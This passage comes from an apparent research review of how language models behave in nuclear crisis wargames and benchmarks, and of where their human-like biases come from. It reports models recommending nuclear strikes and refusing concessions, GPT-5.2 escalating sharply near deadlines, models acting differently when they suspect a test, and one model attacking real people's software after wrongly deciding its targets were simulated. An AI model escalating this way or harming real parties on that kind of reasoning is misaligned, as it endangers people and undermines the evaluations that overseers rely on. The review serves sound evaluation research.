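Lamparth and colleagues then changed the described players, making every team member a "strict pacifist" in some runs and an "aggressive sociopath" in others. Neither description made a statistically significant difference to any model's choices in either move. Ordinary differences in age, gender or profession had no significant effect either. Real teams of pacifists and sociopaths would be very unlikely to give the same advice, so these simulations can't show how a change of personnel would affect a crisis.

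One reason may be that a single model wrote all six players' parts. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when told to argue, which the paper calls "farcical harmony". The agents that Zhu and colleagues built from separate personas did sometimes hold out against their group, at least over the epidemic.

### How Payne's nuclear games work

Payne's tournament used newer models and ran each game to its end. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two models and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. One of the two invented states has better technology and far more nuclear warheads (1,944 against 347), and the other has a much larger army.

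On each turn a player picks one of 30 actions. The players see only descriptions of the actions, but each has a hidden score, and these are some of the steps:

| Score | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| −15 | Stop military activity and propose a ceasefire |
| −5 | Make a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
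| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Strike a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| 1,000 | Attack the enemy's capital and population centres |

Tactical nuclear weapons are those meant for use on a battlefield, while strategic ones are aimed at an enemy's homeland. The scores decide who gains ground. Leaving aside some adjustments, the rule is

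ground gained by A = k × (A's score − B's score)

where k is a constant. A lead of five points of territory ends the game at once. Combat wears down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths don't affect who wins. Another rule makes the first nuclear strike especially useful. Until one side has used a nuclear weapon, a threat against cities counts as only 350 instead of 850 or 950.

Three of the seven scenarios had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other four ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won.

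### Nuclear use without concessions

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached a score of 450 or more. The exception, GPT-5.2 against a copy of itself, ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne describes the 95% as tactical nuclear use, but the steps at 850 and 950 are threats, so a game in which a player went straight to threatening cities would also count. The share of games with an actual strike may therefore be slightly lower.

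All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and Claude never reached it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice.

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 | Games in which it reached 850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 36% |
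| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 29% |

No model chose any of the eight actions with a negative score, not even the ceasefire proposal or the symbolic gesture. In *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for general readers, Payne (2026) wrote that losing models "escalated or died trying". The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times (6.9% of choices). A real government that had advanced into disputed land would probably regard that as a concession, so the result depends partly on which action is scored as zero.

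Threats seldom worked. After a nuclear-level action, which includes signals and threats as well as strikes, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

### Two results that resemble human bias

Kahneman and Renshon would expect people, like the models, to refuse concessions and to gamble when they are losing. But the game gives even an unbiased player good reasons to do both.

Under the territory rule, a player who concedes loses territory to any opponent who doesn't concede at least as much. The scenarios also discourage concessions. In one, allies will defect if the leader backs down. In another, the side that strikes first will probably survive, while the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation". According to a third, the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using these weapons, exists for good reason, but "all options must be considered" when the regime's survival is at stake.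 A person given only such a briefing might also refuse to concede.

The same applies to gambling on the last turn. Suppose a player is behind and a nuclear strike has a probability p of reversing the result. If winning is worth V and the strike costs the player's own country C, striking is better than accepting defeat when

p × V > C

In a real war, a strike could bring retaliation, fallout and damage to the country's standing in the world. In the final turn of Payne's game, these consequences count for almost nothing, so even a small chance of success justifies the strike. A player who wanted to win would therefore act the same way as one who takes irrational risks to escape a loss. Researchers could tell the two apart only if the game penalized players for the damage they cause.

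The lack of a human control group makes the results even harder to interpret. Nobody has shown that people given these briefings and rules would concede more or use fewer nuclear weapons. The fact that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 doesn't show how people would play these games because, as League and Dawson point out, wargames give human players a strong bias towards action that doesn't exist in reality. Payne adds that the historical record may make people look more restrained than they are, because we can observe only the crises that ended without nuclear use.

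The rules can't explain everything, though. In the same alliance crisis, with the same scoring, Claude and Gemini reached a score of 850 within 16 turns, GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575 in 19, and two copies of GPT-5.2 never passed 125. These differences must come from the models or from chance.

### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

GPT-5.2 changed more than any other model in the tournament when games had a deadline. Payne recorded the highest score each model reached in each game. GPT-5.2's median was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It crossed the 450 line in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one.

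In one game about the survival of its regime, GPT-5.2 signalled nuclear posturing on turn 17 and carried it out. On turn 18 it escalated its threat but did less. On turn 19, with one turn left, it ordered multiple tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon on the final turn, reasoning that it would have no later turn in which to recover and that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

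The two accidents inflate the median a little. Replacing them with the actions GPT-5.2 had chosen gives a median of about 790, assuming it had chosen nothing higher earlier in those games. That is still more than four times the median in games without a deadline.

Human bias doesn't predict this pattern well. Someone who takes risks when losing should do so throughout a losing game, but GPT-5.2 stayed restrained while it lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models. Prospect theory can explain part of the jump under a deadline, since the deadline turns a likely loss into a certain one. People also tend to stop cooperating in the last round of a repeated game, when nobody can punish them afterwards. So the jump isn't clearly specific to models. Its size may be, but testing that would require having people play the same game.

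GPT-5.2's average score rose from 78 in open-ended games to 200 in games with a deadline, while Claude and Gemini averaged between 180 and 198 in both. GPT-5.2 was therefore more restrained than the others only in the open-ended games. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one test may behave very differently when time is short.

The deadline may not be the only cause. Payne acknowledges that deadlines were part of particular scenarios, and two of these also described a threat to the survival of the nation or regime. The mineral contest is better evidence of a deadline effect because its stakes were economic and GPT-5.2 still crossed the nuclear threshold in both of its games. The opponents also differed, since GPT-5.2 played Gemini in five of its eight deadline games but in only one of its open-ended games. A cleaner test would run every scenario against every opponent, with and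 without a deadline.

### Newer models answering single questions

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark of August 2026 covers more models and avoids the problem of scoring, because nobody wins or loses. Jensen and colleagues had experts write 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and used real countries as the state that must decide. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five models from Meta and Chinese developers, which together gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

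Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of these answers, and Claude never chose it. Nuclear threats were far more common. The share of answers with either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model.

These figures look much lower than Payne's, but a game gives a player many chances to use a weapon. If a model chose nuclear use 2% of the time and each turn were independent, the chance of at least one use in an 11-turn game, about the average length with a deadline, would be

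1 − 0.98^11 ≈ 0.20

Counting turns therefore explains some of the gap, but not why GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, crossed the threshold in all eight of its deadline games. Something about the game must have made it more prone to cross, such as the opponent's attacks, the menu, the scoring or the approaching end.

Threatening language alone seems to have had little effect. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The share of nuclear answers rose by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 4.1 for GLM and 8.3 for DeepSeek, but did not change significantly for the other five models.

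A model's restraint in a crisis also did not carry over to other decisions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. The limited options may partly explain this. When some models were allowed to write their own answer instead, all those that did so on arms control proposed conditional cooperation.

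### Answers that change when they shouldn't

On 24% of the escalation prompts, a model's five answers to the same prompt included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. No bias on Kahneman and Renshon's list predicts that an adviser given the same briefing twice will recommend a nuclear threat one time and not the other.

| Model | Same answer all five times | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same prompt |
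|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

DeepSeek had the second-highest rate of nuclear answers, but 78% of them came from prompts on which it also gave a non-nuclear answer at least once. It would be misleading to conclude from this average that DeepSeek favours nuclear threats in certain kinds of crisis, because a second try at most of those prompts could have produced a non-nuclear answer. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

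Some of this variation is deliberate, because the researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1, which lets them sometimes pick less likely words. A lower temperature would make the answers more repeatable but not better. Human experts would also disagree with one another, and the benchmark has no human answers to compare with the models' for consistency. But a leader advised by five experts can see them disagree, while someone who asks one model once gets a single confident answer and can't tell that the next run would have differed.

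Jensen and colleagues also cite work by Shrivastava and others in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. They cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. The language shouldn't matter if the facts are the same, but a bilingual official might weigh a nuclear strike differently in Japanese too, so this result also needs a human comparison before anyone can call it specific to machines.

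The number of options can affect how often a model recommends force. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, all since replaced, on 400 scenarios. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was not to use it, but mostly recommended a threat when that was also an option. People also tend to choose middle options, so the model could have copied this habit from them.

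The country a model advises affects its answers more than the added sentences did. In the 2026 benchmark, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when North Korea was the deciding state and in about 10% when the United States was. The pattern was nearly reversed for force in general in the 2025 benchmark, where models recommended it more to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. The two results are compatible, because a state with strong conventional forces needs nuclear threats less. Jensen and colleagues rightly decline to call such differences a bias. States have different doctrines, and a good adviser to Pakistan, which threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, should give different advice from an adviser to China, which has promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

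### Escalation after an order to win

After reading Payne's results and the 2024 simulations by Rivera and colleagues, League and Dawson expected their models to escalate. In the first version of their game, they let two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, set their own aims in a border crisis. The states tested nuclear weapons as a demonstration but avoided war. In the second version, the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance in its favour. The two sides again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. In the third version, Red had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

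They suggest that escalation may depend on a game's objectives rather than the models' disposition. They caution that each version had only a few runs, so the difference could be luck. Unlike in Payne's games, players also had no set goals at first and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The researchers don't know which of these two differences mattered. A menu of 30 actions that includes ten nuclear ones may make nuclear weapons seem like a normal choice.

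Still, the result weakens any claim that models escalate whatever the circumstances. It is also consistent with the objection to Payne's scoring, since both games turned violent when a player had to win. But it does not show that the models' judgment was sound. Red's orders set an aim but did not tell it to use nuclear weapons, and a sensible human general with the same orders might have reported that the aim wasn't worth a nuclear war. GPT-5.2 and Claude also behaved differently in the same alliance crisis, which suggests that disposition and objectives both matter.

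The distinction may be less reassuring for governments than it sounds, because a defence ministry that uses a model will normally give it an objective. If models show restraint only when they have no objective, they will usually not show it when a ministry asks them for advice.

### Players who suspect a test

People in a wargame know it is a game because the organisers tell them. A model has to work this out from its prompt, and recent models often do. Researchers can look for signs that a model suspects a game in the reasoning it writes before it acts, but this may be getting harder. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

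A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. In a post titled *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, which are based on the model's internal states as well as its words. In 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic hasn't estimated how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

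A model that thinks it is being tested might avoid nuclear weapons to make a good impression, in which case the game would understate the danger. Or it might use them freely because nobody can get hurt, in which case the game would overstate it. There is some evidence of the second kind of reasoning outside wargames. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier Anthropic model tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In replays, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

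Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model suspects that the scenario isn't real. This advice seems sound for crisis games, because a model that has concluded from flimsy evidence that a crisis is invented could draw the same conclusion when a government gives it a real one. A human player who fires nuclear weapons in a seminar game won't make that mistake in a real crisis.

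## Whether the patterns come from human text or from later training

Like people, GPT-4o takes more risks when a choice is framed in terms of losses, and it attributes more hostile intent to a ship's sinking when people died. The resemblance doesn't show that the model learned these biases from people, and the cause matters in practice. If a model has only memorised a famous experiment, the bias may never appear in a real crisis, because the crisis won't look like the experiment. If ordinary writing about conflict contains the bias, it probably will appear in a crisis, and developers would have to change the training text or correct the bias afterwards.

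### Five possible routes

A model could pick up a bias from descriptions of people making biased choices. Many memoirs and novels describe leaders who fought on when they should have settled, and a model that learns to predict such text has to learn how those leaders choose. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, state more generally that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word use. One version of this idea is that models pick up a bias toward escalation because scholars have written more about how states escalate than about how they calm a crisis.

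Phrases can also carry a bias, as in Payne's examples "desperate times call for desperate measures" and "what we have, we hold". A model could learn from the first that people who are losing should gamble, even if it never read about anyone who did. Ordinary number words may have a similar effect. Payne cites research by David Mandel, who found that the framing effect in the epidemic task largely disappeared once he accounted for how people interpret the numbers. Someone who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, has a good reason to prefer the certain option only in the gain frame. A model that has learned English usage might interpret the sentences the same way.

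A third possibility is that the model has memorised the test, since its training text includes psychology papers that print both the questions and the usual answers. Post-training could also create a bias if the people who rate a model's answers prefer, say, a sure outcome or a firm reply to aggression. Finally, a model told that it leads a country may predict what such a leader would do instead of working out what would be best.

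These explanations make different predictions.

| Source of the bias | Base model | Newly written scenario | Purely mathematical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices described in text | Bias present | Present if the situation resembles ones in the text | Weak or absent |
| Phrases that carry a bias | Present | Present if the wording calls up the phrase | Absent |
| Memorised test items | Present on famous items | Absent | Absent unless the numbers are the famous ones |
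| Raters' preferences | Absent or weaker | Present | Possible, for example as a liking for sure outcomes |
| Playing a leader | Present if the text sets up the character | Present if the prompt assigns the role | Absent |

The mathematical version does little to distinguish between the explanations, because nearly all of them predict little or no bias there. Payne's framing effects did vanish in symbolic form, but that version also removed the role that the worded scenarios had given the model (leader of State A, chief executive or head coach).

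Pretraining and later training can also combine to produce these patterns. Pretraining might teach a model how losing leaders behave, and post-training might then make it more likely to answer in the role of one.

### Memorised experiments

Payne's newly written crises produced framing effects, so a model can show these effects without having seen the exact test. In one of the symbolic tasks, o3's response mentioned prospect theory but still judged the options equal, so familiarity with the theory didn't produce the bias there.

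Naming the experiment had a much larger effect on another model. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B the epidemic task and an invented problem with the same structure about a logistics failure. Some prompts presented the problem as a routine task, while others named the psychological effect under study. The table shows how much more often the model chose the sure option in the gain frame than in the loss frame, on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. Bose puts the human figure at about 0.50.

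| Problem | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook epidemic | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Invented logistics failure | 0.02 | 0.79 |

If the model had simply reproduced the textbook result, the effect should have been larger for the epidemic. The model seems instead to have produced the result expected of framing experiments in general once the prompt named one. Bose can't distinguish this from a general change in behaviour when a model detects that it is being tested. Each row also uses only one scenario, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.79 may reflect the particular stories.

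The frame may have had some influence despite the near-zero results, because a model with a strong preference can shift toward another option without changing its choice. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) shows this in a model called Jev, which reports a probability for each option. On the original framing task, Jev chose the gamble in only 15 of 500 loss-frame answers, yet the loss frame raised the probability it gave the gamble by an average of 34 percentage points. In an edited version of the task, the loss frame lowered that probability by 11 points. A stable bias shouldn't change direction when a researcher rewrites the story, so the result on the original task may be largely due to how well known that task is.

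Familiar questions can make models look more human in other areas too. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), models matched people's moral ratings of 30 scenarios that were probably close to their training data. When the researchers changed a few words in ways that altered the meaning, people's ratings shifted, but those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini hardly did. For example, people objected to traps for stray cats but accepted traps for rats, while the models rated both as wrong.

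Other framing effects persist when the prompts are reworded. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found framing effects in all seven models it tested on high-stakes advice. For three of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers rewrote the prompts in a conversational style. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss frames in 37% of cases with the original prompts and 34% with the rewritten ones, and the average shift in risk was the same. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could read up to four cards of extra detail before choosing, which made the task less like the textbook one. The frame still affected their choices in 10 of 18 combinations of model and card limit, and six other combinations were inconclusive.

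*The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) tested models on human illusions about time and examined 1,000 pieces of reasoning by Qwen3-32B. The 386 that used phrases such as "psychological studies suggest" led to the expected human answer about as often as the rest did, so a model that mentions psychology in its reasoning isn't necessarily recalling that answer.

Memorisation therefore makes famous test items unreliable, including the epidemic task that Zhu and colleagues used. It can't explain the shifts in Payne's maritime and border crises, though some of those shifts may have been sensible responses to different facts.

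### Biases that grow with instruction tuning

Comparing a model before and after post-training is a more direct test of where a bias comes from. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good answers. The biases they tested included the certainty effect, which Kahneman and Renshon blame for the refusal to accept a sure loss.

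In one version of the test, the model chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the other, both chances were four times as high, which made the $3,000 certain. Someone who compares only expected values would choose the $4,000 gamble both times. The score is the share of answers in which the model chose the $3,000 when it was certain, minus the share in which it chose the $3,000 when it wasn't. The table also includes OLMo, a fully open model that Itzhak and two colleagues tested in 2025.

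| Model family | Base model | After instruction tuning | After training on human feedback as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 | – |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | – |
| OLMo 7B | 0.00 | −0.13 | – |

The increases in GPT-3 and Mistral are large, but the increase in T5 is not statistically significant. Tuned models also became more prone to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. In GPT-3, the score for rejecting invalid arguments with implausible conclusions rose from 0.04 to 0.55 after instruction tuning and to 0.65 in the version also trained on human feedback. OpenAI hasn't published all the differences between these versions, so it is unclear whether the raters' feedback caused the rise.

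A low score in a base model may just mean that the model failed to follow the task. In a related test about choosing between products, the GPT-3 base model picked the last option almost every time. This produced slightly negative scores (−0.15 and −0.17), which reveal little about what it had learned of human choices. Itzhak and colleagues checked for this problem by showing base models a few unrelated example questions and answers, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. Mistral's certainty score jumped from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 of its tuned version without examples. Mistral had evidently acquired the bias in pretraining, and it appeared once the examples showed the format. The other base models' scores stayed low, so Mistral's result can't be extended to all of them.

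### Swapping the tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) describes an experiment designed to separate the effects of pretraining from those of finetuning. The researchers used OLMo 7B and the 11-billion-parameter T5 because both models' training data was public and finetuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions.

1. They tuned each base model on its usual set of instructions three times, changing only the random seed, which affects such things as the order of the examples. This showed how much the biases vary by chance.
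2. They swapped the instructions. OLMo learned from Flan, the set made for T5, and T5 learned from Tulu-2, the set used for OLMo. With three seeds for each pairing, this gave 12 tuned models.
3. They measured 32 biases in every model, mostly with a benchmark of 30,000 test cases, and treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space. Models with similar biases lie close together.
4. They grouped the points by base model and then by instruction set, and compared how well each grouping separated them.

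The measure of separation, called the silhouette score, is calculated for each model and then averaged:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here, a is the model's average distance from the other models in its own group, and b is its average distance from those in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
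|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction set | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models built from the same base model had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instructions. Grouping models by instruction set was barely better than grouping them at random, although its effect was statistically significant in a finer analysis of individual scenarios. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers showed the same pattern.

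Itzhak and colleagues conclude that these biases come mainly from pretraining. The comparison between the stages supports this conclusion, but a score of 0.104 is low. Models with different base models were only about 12% further apart than models with the same one, so much of the variation comes from other sources, including chance. The retuned models' scores, averaged over three seeds, correlated only moderately with those of the original tuned versions, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

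The swap also can't detect an effect that both instruction sets share. If, hypothetically, each set raised one bias by 0.3 in every model, all 12 models would be more biased than before tuning, but the distances between them and the silhouette scores wouldn't change. One belief-bias score did rise in both OLMo (from 0.00 to 0.53) and T5 (from 0.03 to 0.39) when their developers tuned them. The 2023 and 2025 results are therefore compatible. Tuning may bring out biases in general, while pretraining does more to determine which ones.

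In this experiment, "pretraining" also includes differences in model size and design, because OLMo and T5 differ in both as well as in the text they learned from. To save money, the researchers tuned only a small set of added weights, which may understate the effect of full tuning.

### Raters' preferences or example answers

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found two biases that seem to come from turning a model into a chatbot. In moral dilemmas, models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Most models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, while its base model and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither.

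*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Maier blames the biases on training towards what the company and its users consider good chatbot behaviour. That is plausible, but comparing a base model with a finished chatbot can't separate the effect of raters' preferences from that of the example answers developers also use in training.

Ge and colleagues could examine each stage of post-training separately because the developers of Olmo 3 released versions from several points in the process. Neither training on pairs of better and worse answers nor later reinforcement learning had a systematic effect on choices between lotteries. Ge and colleagues therefore suspect that the early stage, in which the model imitates example answers, causes most of the difference between conversational and reasoning models. For risky choices, this counts against the explanation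 based on raters.

Some evidence from models' internal activity also suggests that post-training changes more than style. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied seven ways a misleading cue can change a model's answer. In tuned models, the researchers could detect all seven about equally well from internal activity. In the matching base models, they could clearly detect only the tendency to accept an answer that the user suggests. If hawkish biases behaved the same way, a developer could not find them all by inspecting the base model.

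A preference for inaction would make a model less likely to recommend either a strike or a concession. The tendency to say "no" is harder to label as hawkish or dovish, because a model with it might answer "no" to both "Should the navy open fire?" and "Should the navy hold its fire?" Researchers should ask the question both ways before calling such a model a hawk or a dove.

### The untuned model in the 2024 simulations

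*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence about training and escalation. In its simulations, eight invented nations, all played by the same model, interacted for 14 days. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a menu of 27, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran five models, all long since replaced, ten times in each of three starting situations. Four were tuned chatbots, and the fifth was the base model of GPT-4.

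They gave each action a score from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use and added up the scores. These are the results for the situation with no initial conflict:

| Model | Violent but non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.78 |
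| Claude 2 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.79 |

The base model was by far the most violent, but GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher escalation score. GPT-3.5 took about twice as many actions, and the score adds up small provocations as well as attacks. Under the published weights, nuclear actions account for more than half of the base model's score and about 3% of GPT-3.5's.

It is reasonable to conclude that post-training restrained GPT-4, although the tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 still used nuclear weapons occasionally. The base model's behavior doesn't show that human text made it aggressive, because it may simply have been bad at the game. A player choosing at random from 27 actions would pick each one 3.7% of the time, so if two of them were nuclear, it would pick a nuclear action about 7% of the time. The base model once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." That could be an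 imitation of a reckless leader or just an easy way to continue the text.

The base model also had a shorter prompt than the others because it could read less text at once. Rivera and colleagues left out the record of past actions and gave it only a summary of their consequences. They report that changes to the prompt made no significant difference, but a model with less information may still act more erratically.

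A comparison of one base model with one tuned version can't show which part of training made the difference, or whether other model families would behave the same way. The simulations also didn't measure bias in the sense used here, because nobody changed the framing or an author's name to see whether decisions shifted. The same paper suggests, as a hypothesis that still needs testing, that scholarship on escalation skews models.

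### Errors that people don't make

If models learned their biases from human writing, their mistakes should look like human mistakes, but in a 2024 study most did not. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) tested seven models on 12 classic reasoning problems, ten times each, and sorted the wrong answers by whether they matched the usual human error. GPT-3.5 made that error most often, in 22% of its answers, or about a third of its wrong ones. Claude 2 had the highest share of human-like errors among its wrong answers, at about 37%.

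Many of the other mistakes were plain confusion. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses a door and can later keep it or switch to another. Llama 2 wrote that keeping the door would lose and switching would win, but concluded that the choice made no difference. The same model often answered the same question differently on another try.

Such confusion was partly a sign of weak models. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite earlier work on a series of OpenAI models, which went from making mostly odd mistakes to making mostly typical human mistakes and then, with GPT-4, to giving mostly correct answers. Human-like error could therefore be a stage that models pass through. That may be true for puzzles with a right answer, but the framing effects found in late 2026 show that it isn't yet true for advice about risk.

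In 2026, Bose found differences between people and language models that are harder to dismiss as incompetence. In the human baseline, people were about 35 percentage points more likely to continue a failing project if they had already spent money on it. Past spending had almost no effect on gpt-oss-120B in any condition, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. However, the prompts said that continuing had poor prospects, which made the right choice easier to see.

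People's estimates also move towards any number they have just read, even when they know something about the subject. On general-knowledge questions, the number in the prompt had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's answers. On questions about invented quantities, the model answered with almost exactly that number, which may be sensible when no other information is available.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models absorb whatever errors are common in text. Human writing must contain many examples of people putting more money into failing investments, and textbooks describe that bias as often as they describe framing. An explanation based on text would have to account for why this model shows one bias when prompted but not the other.

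### From lotteries and dilemmas to crises

Of the experiments that compared stages of training, only the simulations by Rivera and colleagues involved an adversary who could retaliate, and they didn't measure bias. The others used lotteries, logic problems, shopping decisions and moral dilemmas, mostly with small or old models. The list of 32 biases included framing and loss aversion, but the swap's main result concerns the overall pattern, so it can't show where any single hawkish bias comes from. Developers of current models also use much more post-training than those experiments did.

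A model's biases and the amount of force it uses may have different sources. After tuning, GPT-3 and Mistral were more prone to the certainty effect, while the tuned GPT-4 used far less violence than its base model. Post-training might produce a model that rarely recommends force but reacts more strongly when choices are framed as losses. A test that counted only nuclear strikes would show an improvement in that model but would not detect the stronger bias.

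Role-play matters particularly in crises because nearly every crisis prompt assigns a role. In Bose's experiment, one sentence reversed the framing effect. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others, the score on the epidemic task fell from 0.62 to −0.32. In the simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, where one model wrote the lines of a whole team, descriptions of the players made no significant difference. A role may therefore matter more when a model answers for itself.

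Open models with published training stages, such as Olmo 3, would allow a direct test. Researchers could give the model from each stage the same newly written crisis in a gain frame and a loss frame. The model would respond to each frame once as the country's leader and once as an unnamed analyst, and researchers would record the force it recommends and the size of the framing effect. A framing effect in the base model, when prompted with a few examples of the format, would point to pretraining, while one that appeared only in the leader's role would point to role-play. To test the suggestion about scholarship, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes the writing on deterrence and escalation. That is affordable only for small models, which may not play a crisis game well enough to give a meaningful result.

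## Whether remedies for human bias work on models

Users usually can't retrain a model, but they can change its instructions, let it reason for longer or ask it the same question in several ways. Psychologists have tried similar remedies on people, although several have little effect. If models have learned human biases, the remedies that help people might also help models.

### Warning about the bias

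Kahneman and Renshon report that people who have learned about the fundamental attribution error still make it. A warning can help a model slightly more. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers told a model that overreacted to recent changes in its financial forecasts to avoid "extrapolation bias". The measure of overreaction, where zero means none, moved only from −0.456 to −0.438 for the least persistent data, and from −0.260 to −0.150 for the most persistent. Further training on rational forecasts left no statistically significant bias. Such training needs examples with known right answers, which researchers can get from forecasting exercises but not from crises.

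General advice to be careful can make models less accurate. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told three older models to "base your decision only on the objective facts and expected outcomes", and accuracy on judgment tasks fell by 4.4%. Framing biases shrank, but some biases in financial reasoning grew, so a ministry that checked only for framing would have missed the harm. A different instruction worked far better against the models' tendency to pick whichever option came first, which Huang and colleagues attribute to how developers train models rather than to human psychology.

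The researchers also tried a remedy that has no human counterpart. They found patterns in two models' internal activity that corresponded to biases, and subtracted them while the models answered. This cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, but correcting judgment biases lowered one model's scores on tests of general ability by up to 19 percentage points.

Another approach is to ask a model to reconsider its answer. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked models the title question after they had answered, and the models listed possible biases and counterarguments. But a model can describe an error without correcting it. In Payne's tournament, for example, Claude questioned its own judgment and still threatened a nuclear strike.

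Structured revision may do more. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) turned five psychological interventions against stereotyping into procedures for models. Guided self-revision, with or without extra training, outperformed eleven other methods on average. Nobody has shown that these procedures reduce a model's suspicion of an adversary.

### Thinking for longer

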